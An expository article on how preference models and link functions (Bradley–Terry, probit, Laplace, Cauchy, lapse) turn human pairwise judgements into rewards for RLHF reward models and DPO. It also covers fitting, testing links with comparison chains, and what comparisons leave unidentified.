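# Utility models and link functions in learning from human preferences

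## How a preference model turns judgements into a reward

A preference model describes mathematically how a person's valuations of two options lead to a choice between them. Researchers first used such models to describe how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and how travellers choose a means of transport, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Developers now use the same models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots, and some robots and game-playing agents, on people's judgements instead of a hand-written objective. Usually, a labeller compares two outputs and marks the better one. The training procedure has to turn many such comparisons into a reward, a number for each output. A second round of training can then train the system to produce outputs with higher rewards.

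A judgement records only which of two options one person picked on one occasion, not how much better that option was. A reward represents both the order of the options and the size of the differences between them, so the preference model has to supply the sizes.

### One comparison and what it takes to learn from it

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A labeller reads both and picks the polite one.

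To learn anything from this pick, the developer has to assume that the labeller was responding to some value attached to each answer. This value is called the utility, written $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, or the reward when a system trains on it. Overall quality is the obvious candidate when comparing two chat answers. In other settings it is less clear what the person evaluates, and the value may depend on a reference point from which the person counts gains and losses.

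The developer also assumes that labellers' choices depend only on the utility gap, which is the utility of one answer minus the utility of the other. Labellers then split in the same proportions between two excellent answers one unit apart as between two poor answers one unit apart. The assumption also rules out cycles, so if labellers pick A over B and B over C more often than not, they must also pick A over C more often than not.

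The link function turns the utility gap between two answers into the probability that one is preferred to the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two minimal requirements for a link $F$. It must increase with the gap, so that a better answer is more likely to win, and it must satisfy $F(d) = 1 - F(-d)$, so that the two answers' chances of winning add up to one. Answers of equal utility therefore each win half the time. Many curves meet both requirements, but they differ in how quickly the probability approaches one as the gap grows.

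Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, puts the whole model in one line:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller picks $y_1$. Kallus treats both $r$ and $F$ as unknown. Most applied work fixes $F$ in advance and learns only $r$.

### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry formula

In the random utility model, utilities are fixed but the judge perceives them with noise, so the same pair can get different judgements. The judge compares $r(x,y_1) + \varepsilon_1$ with $r(x,y_2) + \varepsilon_2$, where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random, and picks the larger. The judge therefore prefers $y_1$ exactly when $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$ is smaller than the utility gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. This makes the link function the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$, so choosing a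 link function means making an assumption about the noise.

The noise has two interpretations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses it to let one decision-maker respond differently when the same pair comes up again. Kallus interprets it as variation between individuals around a common average. The formula is the same in both cases, although learning from one inconsistent person is rather different from learning from many people who disagree.

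When the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + v_2} = \sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $v_i = e^{r(x,y_i)}$ and $d$ is the utility gap between the two answers.

Normally distributed noise gives the probit (Thurstone) model instead. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players. The Elo system for chess uses the same curve on a different scale.

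Suppose the polite answer has a utility one unit above the curt one. Under Bradley–Terry, labellers then pick the polite answer $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of the time. The odds are 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, because the utility gap in this model always equals the log-odds of the choice. (For chess players, a gap of 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.) A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by the same factor but raises the probability by less. Near certainty, a tiny change in how often people choose an answer therefore implies a large change in its utility. For example, choice rates of 99% and 99.9% imply gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but the two rates are hard to tell apart in a sample of a few hundred judgements.

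### Fitting the reward model

In practice developers run the formula backwards, from choices to utilities. They collect a dataset $D$ of prompts, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They then look for the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded choices would have been most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. With a logistic link this amounts to minimising the loss

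$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one unit above the rejected one, the comparison adds $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss. If it scores the chosen answer one unit below, the comparison adds 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer, so the gradient is nearly three times as large in the second case.

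Suppose 100 labellers judge the same pair and 73 pick the polite answer. The loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, almost exactly 1. If all 100 pick it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the gap stays finite only because the network is limited or training stops early. Real datasets seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair, so the network has to infer the gap from how people judged similar answers to similar prompts.

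*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all comparisons from one prompt together, which fixed the problem. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so the loss does not determine where zero lies. The researchers therefore shifted the rewards so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

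### Training the language model, and the drift penalty

The next step uses the fitted reward to change the language model itself. Researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability of each answer given the prompt. The version from before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

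The second term is the drift penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually optimize the full objective by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy.

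On paper the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the two emails again, with a gap of 1, and suppose that the reference policy produced them equally often. With $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours the polite answer by 2.72 to 1, the same odds as the labellers. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 7.4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 22,000 to 1.

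The trained model's behaviour thus depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign, and that size depends on the link function. If the wrong link doubled every gap, a developer could double $\beta$ to recover the same policy. But no single value of $\beta$ can correct an error that stretches large gaps more than small ones.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two steps. They solve the equation above for the reward:

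$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and drops out of the utility gap. What is left contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ in training, the implied utility gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is

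$$g_\theta = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which is larger the more the policy favours the chosen answer beyond what the reference policy already did. With this gap in place of the reward model's, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(g_\theta)\big].$$

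Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has tripled the probability of the polite email and cut that of the curt one to a third. The implied reward gap is $0.5 \times \ln 9$, or 1.10, so the model implicitly predicts that 75% of labellers would pick the polite email. DPO uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training. In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as training with PPO.

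DPO still relies on a preference model. As Kallus points out, DPO comes from plugging the logistic link into the likelihood as if it were known. A developer who believed in another link could use that instead.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the equivalence with two-step training also requires some setting of the language model's parameters to express the true reward. Otherwise, DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry judge. Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the parameter because the first usually wins. The second answer, which is the best, becomes less likely than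 the first, and the average reward falls below where it started. Two-step training cannot lower the average in this way if it has the true reward. The failure comes from the policy's limited flexibility rather than the link, but the two causes are easy to confuse when a DPO-trained model performs poorly.

### Fit, robustness and interpretability

Developers can judge a choice of utility and link by three standards, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

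Fit is how well the model predicts judgements that it did not train on. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose judgements they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. These figures are close to the rate at which the training labellers agreed with each other, which was 72.6%. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. A model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority choice could score anywhere from about 73%, if the disagreement is concentrated in toss-up pairs, to about 84%, if it is spread evenly over all pairs.

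Accuracy at predicting the winner is also a weak test of the link. Every link gives a probability of one half when the utility gap is zero, so for a given set of utilities, every link predicts the same winner. Distinguishing between links requires checking the predicted probabilities, for instance by the average log-loss on held-out comparisons.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed preference model and the process that produced the judgements. Some is always present, because nobody has a perfect model of human judgement. A method is robust to the extent that misspecification does little damage to the reward it infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that for any dataset with continuous actions, they could adversarially construct a human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed one but makes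 the inferred reward badly wrong. They also found that the expected squared error in the reward parameters grows at most linearly with the error in the human model under strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of the observed behaviour to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters vary.

Their results concern demonstrations, where a person acts, so they apply only loosely to comparisons. With a logistic link, the corresponding curvature is 0.25 at a gap of zero and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5, so any similar guarantee for comparisons would probably be weakest for pairs on which almost all labellers agree.

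Interpretability concerns what the fitted numbers mean. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much they care about the difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives two examples. In one, two answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the model assigns both improvements about the same gap.

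The unit of the gap is uncertain as well. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows the noise to vary from prompt to prompt, and choices then determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. This is usually expressed with a rationality parameter, which multiplies the utility gap inside the link and is larger for a less noisy judge. The reward-model loss above implicitly sets this parameter to 1 for every labeller and every prompt, so a small fitted gap may mean that two answers are nearly equally good, or that the people who compared them found it hard to tell which was better.

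## Link functions and the noise each assumes

A link function is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two noise terms, so each link is an assumption about how judges err. The common links give nearly the same choice probabilities when two options are close in utility. They give different probabilities that a judge will pick a clearly worse option, so the choice of link affects the size of the large gaps in a fitted reward.

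### Normal noise and the probit link

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed the oldest of these models in 1927, in "A Law of Comparative Judgment". He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. In his account, each option makes an impression on the judge that varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. Suppose that the impressions are independent and normal, with means $r_1$ and $r_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their difference is then also normal, with mean $r_1 - r_2$ and variance $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, so

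$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same formula for reward models.

In this general form, the choice probability depends on the standard deviations as well as the utility gap. A gap of 1 gives 76% if both standard deviations are 1, but 62% if one of them is 3. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, gives every option the same standard deviation. If we then choose the unit of utility so that the denominator is 1, the choice probability becomes $\Phi(r_1 - r_2)$, the probit link.

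Case V also allows correlated impressions, as long as the correlation is the same for every pair. A labeller in a generous mood may like both answers more than usual, but the shared increase cancels when the labeller compares them. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that the correlated version makes exactly the same predictions as an independent one with rescaled utilities.

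Normal noise is plausible if an impression is the sum of many small, unrelated influences. Thurstone kept the normal distribution because the scale values it gave agreed closely with his data, but he suggested that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried".

### Gumbel noise and the logistic link

Bradley and Terry's formula gives option 1 a probability of $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, where $v_i = e^{r_i}$. The formula has no noise term, but the psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that Gumbel noise produces the same probabilities.

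The proof is easiest to follow as a race between alarm clocks. Give each option a clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at an average rate of $v_i$ rings per minute. The chance that clock 1 rings before clock 2 is $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, because at every moment the two clocks are likely to ring in proportion to their rates. The ringing time of clock $i$ is $T_i = Y_i/v_i$, where $Y_i$ is an exponential variable with rate 1. Taking minus the logarithm gives

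$$-\ln T_i = r_i - \ln Y_i .$$

The clock that rings first has the smallest $T_i$ and so the largest $-\ln T_i$. The term $-\ln Y_i$ follows the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. A judge who adds Gumbel noise to each utility and picks the larger total therefore chooses each option with the same probability that it wins the race. With any number of options, the probability of choosing option 1 is $v_1$ divided by the sum of all the rates.

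(Yellott calls the Gumbel distribution "double exponential", a name that other writers give to the Laplace distribution.)

The largest of many independent random quantities often has an approximately Gumbel distribution. Gumbel noise would therefore suit a judge whose impression of an answer came from the most striking of its many features, while normal noise would suit one who summed them all. There is little direct evidence for either account. Thurstone could hardly have considered the Gumbel distribution, since statisticians only began paying attention to it in 1928.

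A single family of models connects the two links. Hal Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) describes each comparison as a contest in which both options score points at random and the first to reach $r$ points wins. (Here $r$ is a number of points, not a utility.) A contest to one point is the race between clocks, which gives Bradley–Terry. As $r$ grows, the luck in individual points averages out and the model approaches Thurstone's.

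### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic form another way in 1959, from his choice axiom, a condition on observable choices that makes no reference to noise. When no option is ever certain to be chosen, the axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If guests pick coffee twice as often as tea when those are the only drinks, they must still do so when the host also offers milk as a drink.

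To derive the formula, take any option as a yardstick and let $v_i$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ divided by the probability of choosing the yardstick. The axiom makes this ratio the same in every set of options. Since the probabilities in a set $S$ must add up to one,

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

For two options this is Bradley and Terry's formula, and the utility is $\ln v_i$.

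The axiom makes implausible predictions when some options resemble each other. In the example with two emails to a professor, 73% of labellers chose the polite email over the curt one. If they could also choose a second polite email that differs from the first by one comma, the axiom predicts shares of 42% for each polite email and 16% for the curt one. The curt email would lose more than a third of its supporters to a near-copy of an answer they had already turned down. It seems more likely that the two polite emails would split the 73%. This objection applies to choices from three or more answers. A model of pairs needs only part of the axiom, namely that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C.

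Yellott found a weaker condition that also singles out Gumbel noise. Suppose a host offers one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, and then ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the share of guests who take coffee should not change. If the noise on every cup is independent, the best of ten Gumbel impressions is also Gumbel, shifted up by $\ln 10$. Every drink gains the same amount, so the shares do not change. The best of ten normal impressions varies less than a single one, so under Thurstone's model the most popular drink would gain share. Among the models Yellott studied, where the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, only Gumbel noise keeps the shares unchanged for every number of cups.

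Pairwise choices alone cannot establish that judges' noise is Gumbel. Luce's axiom holds for pairs whenever the difference between the noise terms is logistic, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry reward model directly from that assumption. Yellott points out that some other distributions also have logistic differences, though they are too contrived for anyone to propose as a psychological model. Choices among three options would rule them out. Pairwise choices can identify normal noise, however, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a normal difference can come only from normal terms.

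### Linear, Laplace and Cauchy links

The simplest alternative puts uniform noise on the comparison itself. If the noise difference is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-c$ and $c$, the link is a straight line,

$$F(d) = \tfrac12 + \frac{d}{2c} \quad \text{for } -c \le d \le c,$$

and stays at 0 or 1 outside that range. With $c = 2$, a gap of 1 gives 75% and a gap of 2 gives certainty. Putting independent uniform noise on each option does not produce this link, since the difference then has a triangular distribution and the curve bends gradually towards its ceiling. The hard ceiling makes the linear link a poor description of real labellers, because one slip of the mouse on a one-sided pair is enough to contradict it. It is useful as a contrast, and the simulations in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) generate choices from it in order to test algorithms that assume a logistic link.

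Exponential noise on each option gives a Laplace difference and the link

$$F(d) = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-d} \quad \text{for } d \ge 0,$$

with $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$ for negative gaps. The zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in 1969 that leads to the same predictions for pairs by a different mechanism. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and the animal's level of excitation fluctuates. If the excitation exceeds only the lower threshold, the animal takes the better option. If it exceeds both, the animal picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the animal waits for another fluctuation. An option that wins only 10% of the time is then one whose threshold the excitation clears in 20% of the trials that end in a choice, half of which it wins.

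The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, so heavy that it has no mean. Its link is

$$F(d) = \tfrac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan d,$$

and it describes a judge who now and then makes an enormous error. Start from the gap at which the better option wins 75% of the time and make it ten times as large. Under the Cauchy link the worse option still wins 3.2% of the time. Under the logistic link it wins about once in 59,000 comparisons.

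Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, also list a Weibull model and the complementary log-log model. In its standard form, $1 - \exp(-e^{d})$, the complementary log-log function gives the first of two equally good options a 63% chance of being preferred. This violates the symmetry that a preference link needs, unless the order of presentation really favours one option that much.

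### Judges who sometimes answer at random

A labeller may misread the prompt or click without looking. The lapse link represents this by letting the judge ignore the options with probability $\lambda$ and toss a coin instead:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = (1-\lambda)\,F(r_1 - r_2) + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The choice probability now stays between $\lambda/2$ and $1 - \lambda/2$, however large the utility gap. If 10% of judgements are lapses, the best possible answer beats the worst 95% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a more general formula in which lapses may favour either option, to a degree that varies by pair. The lapse link is the special case in which lapses are split evenly between the two options.

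Lapses and heavy-tailed noise both make upsets more common. As the utility gap between two options grows, the upset rate falls slowly towards zero under the Cauchy link but levels off above zero under the lapse link. Estimating a particular labeller's lapse rate is part of the topic of judgement reliability, as is the rationality parameter.

### Testing a link with a chain of comparisons

A single pair can never contradict a link, because some gap will reproduce any choice rate short of the link's ceiling. Three pairs can. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so a link $F$ predicts

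$$P(A \succ C) = F\big(F^{-1}(0.9) + F^{-1}(0.9)\big).$$

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the logistic link, the odds of 9 to 1 at each step multiply to 81 to 1, so A beats C with probability 98.8%. Under the probit link, 90% corresponds to a utility gap of 1.28, and doubling the gap gives 99.5%. Under the Laplace link, C beats A with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 2%, so A wins 98% of the time. Under the Cauchy link, the gap is $\tan(0.4\pi)$, or 3.08, and doubling it raises the probability only to 94.9%. Under the linear link, each step covers 80% of the distance from 50% to 100%, so two steps go past 100% and A should always beat C.

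The same calculation at other rates shows where the links part company.

| Link | Both steps 55% | Both steps 75% | Both steps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Probit | 59.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Logistic | 59.9% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Laplace | 59.5% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy | 59.8% | 85.2% | 94.9% |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 59.9% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

When both steps are 55%, the predictions lie within half a percentage point of each other. Any smooth link is almost a straight line through one half when the utility gap is near zero. The slopes of these lines may differ, but the unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can rescale it to make them equal. Close comparisons therefore help to fix the unit but provide almost no information about the link's shape.

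At large utility gaps, the shape of the link determines how quickly upsets, in which the lower-utility option is chosen, become rare. Each extra unit of utility divides the odds of an upset by the same factor under the logistic link, and by an ever larger factor under the probit. Under the Cauchy link, the upset rate falls only in inverse proportion to the gap. The links disagree even more when they are used to infer utilities from choice rates. If one unit is the gap that produces a 75% choice rate, an option that wins 99.9% of the time is 4.6 units ahead under the probit link, 6.3 under the logistic, 9.0 under the Laplace and 318 under the Cauchy. A developer who trains on the fitted gaps would therefore be using very different rewards depending on the link, although every link reproduces both choice rates exactly.

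Yellott proved that two strictly increasing links that come from independent, identically distributed noise agree on every possible chain only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, so the test can in principle tell any other pair apart. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the logistic version of the condition to construct preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce. In its example, answer *a* beats *c* in 41.4% of comparisons and beats *d* in 12.6%. The logistic link then requires *c* to beat *d* in 17% of comparisons, so no Bradley–Terry reward can fit all three rates if the third is different.

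A failed chain is harder to interpret in practice. In the table, Cauchy noise and a logistic judge with 10% lapses give almost the same prediction for the 90% chain, 94.9% and 94.7%. With five steps of 90%, the predictions are further apart, at 97.9% and 95.0%. Unequal noise can also look like heavy tails. Suppose all the noise is normal, but judges perceive B precisely and A and C equally vaguely. If they prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time, they will prefer A to C 96.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% if the noise were equal. A researcher who assumed equal noise would wrongly reject the normal distribution.

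### How well each link fits human judgements

The oldest evidence on fit mostly shows that pair comparisons do not distinguish between link functions. Luce's 1959 book tabulated the pair-comparison predictions of his choice axiom and of Thurstone's Case V, which Yellott describes as virtually identical. With the best choice of units, the logistic and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. Dawkins reported a large set of pair-comparison data in 1969, and according to Yellott the threshold model, the choice axiom and Case V all fitted it very well. The data came from animal behaviour research, so they are at best indirect evidence about people who compare texts. But they show that even the Laplace link, which differs more from the probit than the logistic does, can be hard to rule out.

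*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (Kornbrot, 1978) found that a Thurstone model fit people's judgments clearly better than Luce's choice model, but it tested sorting into categories rather than choices between pairs. Two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs that rewarded a bias. The data showed no significant departures from the Thurstone model but large departures from Luce's, especially when the payoffs encouraged bias. Because this Thurstone model used logistic rather than normal noise, the result counts against Luce's account of how people use categories but doesn't show which kind of noise fits better. Two subjects are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

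A direct comparison of fixed links on language-model data would fit the same reward model to the same human judgements under each link and report log-loss on held-out comparisons. Published results of this kind are scarce, both for preference datasets and for chatbot-arena votes, in which website visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The logistic link's dominance in RLHF is thus based on little evidence that it fits labellers' judgements better than other links do.

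*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which covers judgements of qualities such as loudness and distortion, treats Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model as two cases of a generalised linear model. When the list of options is fixed, a researcher can fit either model with ordinary regression software and switch between them by changing one setting.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. For the 90% chain, the logistic link predicts two or three upsets in 200 judgements of A against C and the probit predicts one, a difference too small to show which link is right. If the logistic link were true, its average log-loss on this pair would be only 0.0034 lower than the probit's. Even if the gaps were known exactly, that advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 3,000 held-out judgements.

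Most preference datasets contain few pairs as one-sided as this. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so many of their comparisons fell in the range where links are nearly indistinguishable. Harmlessness judgements may distinguish the links better. If disagreement were spread evenly over the pairs, the 86% agreement in the RMB benchmark would correspond to about 92% of annotators preferring the same response in a typical pair.

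Chatbot arenas collect many votes on the same pair of models, but pooling those votes across prompts can make voters who follow the logistic link appear to lapse. Suppose one prompt in ten is so easy that all models answer it equally well, and voters split evenly on those prompts. Suppose also that the utility gap between any two models is the same on every other prompt, and that voters there follow the logistic link exactly. The pooled votes then follow the lapse link with $\lambda = 0.1$, although nobody has lapsed. A comparison of links on pooled votes would partly measure the mix of prompts, so a fair test has to let the utility gap vary from prompt to prompt.

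### Why developers choose logistic or probit

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the canonical way to train a reward model. The loss is standard largely because it is convenient. The logistic function has a simple formula that common machine-learning software computes reliably, and the loss has a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, however far the reward model's prediction is from a judgement.

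The link determines how strongly a surprising choice affects the fit. Suppose the reward model puts the rejected answer 10 logistic units above the chosen one, perhaps because the labeller clicked on the wrong answer. The logistic gradient is almost exactly 1. With the units matched, the probit gradient is about 3.5 and keeps growing with the gap, because such an error is almost impossible under normal noise and the rewards must change a lot to explain it. Under the linear link, the choice has probability zero if the gap exceeds the ceiling, which makes the loss infinite. Under the Cauchy and lapse links, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so the judgement has little effect on the fit.

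That tolerance can make training harder. With the logistic, probit and Laplace links, the loss is a convex function of the utility gap, so if each option has its own freely adjustable utility, any local minimum is also a global one. The Cauchy and lapse links lack this guarantee. Their small gradients also slow the correction when the reward model starts out badly wrong about a pair. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters under any link, so the guarantee matters less there than for a ranking of a few dozen options.

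Zhang and Ying offer another reason, noting that the Bradley–Terry and probit models are often the most accurate and the easiest to implement when utilities are close. Ease of implementation is a fair reason to choose either model, but accuracy in that range is a weak one, because nearly every link gives the same probabilities there.

The probit link has its own following among researchers who need to know how uncertain a utility estimate is. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, model the utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. Adding normal noise to normal uncertainty gives another normal variable. If the current belief about a utility gap has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the predicted probability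 of a choice is therefore

$$\int \Phi(d)\, \mathcal{N}(d;\, m, s^2)\, \mathrm{d}d = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

Under the probit link with unit noise, a utility gap known to be 1 gives a preference probability of 84%, while a normally distributed gap with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives 76%. Averaging over the same uncertainty under the logistic link requires an integral with no closed form.

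Updating the belief after a choice is harder, because the result is no longer normal. Benavoli and Azzimonti recount that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani, who introduced the method in 2005, approximated the updated belief with a normal distribution around its peak. Later work showed that with a probit likelihood the updated belief is exactly a skew Gaussian process, which a computer can sample efficiently without discarding any draws.

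Tracking uncertainty about utility matters most when a system can ask only a few questions. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a system that matches a user to a suitable language model from a short series of comparisons, so it must choose which models to compare again while it still knows little about the user. The paper argues for the probit here on the grounds that Bradley–Terry methods mainly deliver point estimates. This somewhat overstates the difference, since statisticians have also developed Bayesian versions of the older paired-comparison models. A developer can track uncertainty with either link, but the probit makes the calculation easier when the prior beliefs about utility are normal.

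## What comparisons reveal about utility and what they leave open

Telling two links apart can take thousands of judgements, and some questions about utility would stay open however many were collected. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would determine its value. When the link $F$ is known, comparisons identify the utility gap between any two answers that labellers compare. If a share $p$ of labellers pick the first answer, the gap is $F^{-1}(p)$. Comparisons never identify the utilities themselves. If the link is unknown or the noise varies from pair to pair, comparisons may identify little more than the order of the answers.

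### Constants, chains and scale

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged. Since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, so $r(x,y) + b(x)$ fits the data exactly as well as $r(x,y)$ for any function $b$. A reward of 5 for an email and 3 for a poem therefore doesn't mean that the email is the better answer. A developer who kept every answer with a reward above 4, whatever its prompt, would partly be selecting on arbitrary constants.

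The trained policy doesn't depend on these constants, because they cancel when the probabilities of all answers to a prompt are made to sum to one. Developers can therefore choose them for convenience. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider subtracting the average reward that the reference policy earns on each prompt, which helps to stabilise training. Estimating that average for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so they suggest using one average over all prompts instead.

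A chain of comparisons connecting two answers identifies the utility gap between them, even if nobody has compared them directly. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the gap between A and C could be anything. Reward models estimate such gaps by treating similar answers alike. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a dataset supports this with a quantity they call connectivity. They take two candidate reward functions and divide their disagreement on the training pairs by their disagreement on the answers that matter at test time. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is zero, two reward functions can agree on essentially every training comparison and still disagree on the test.

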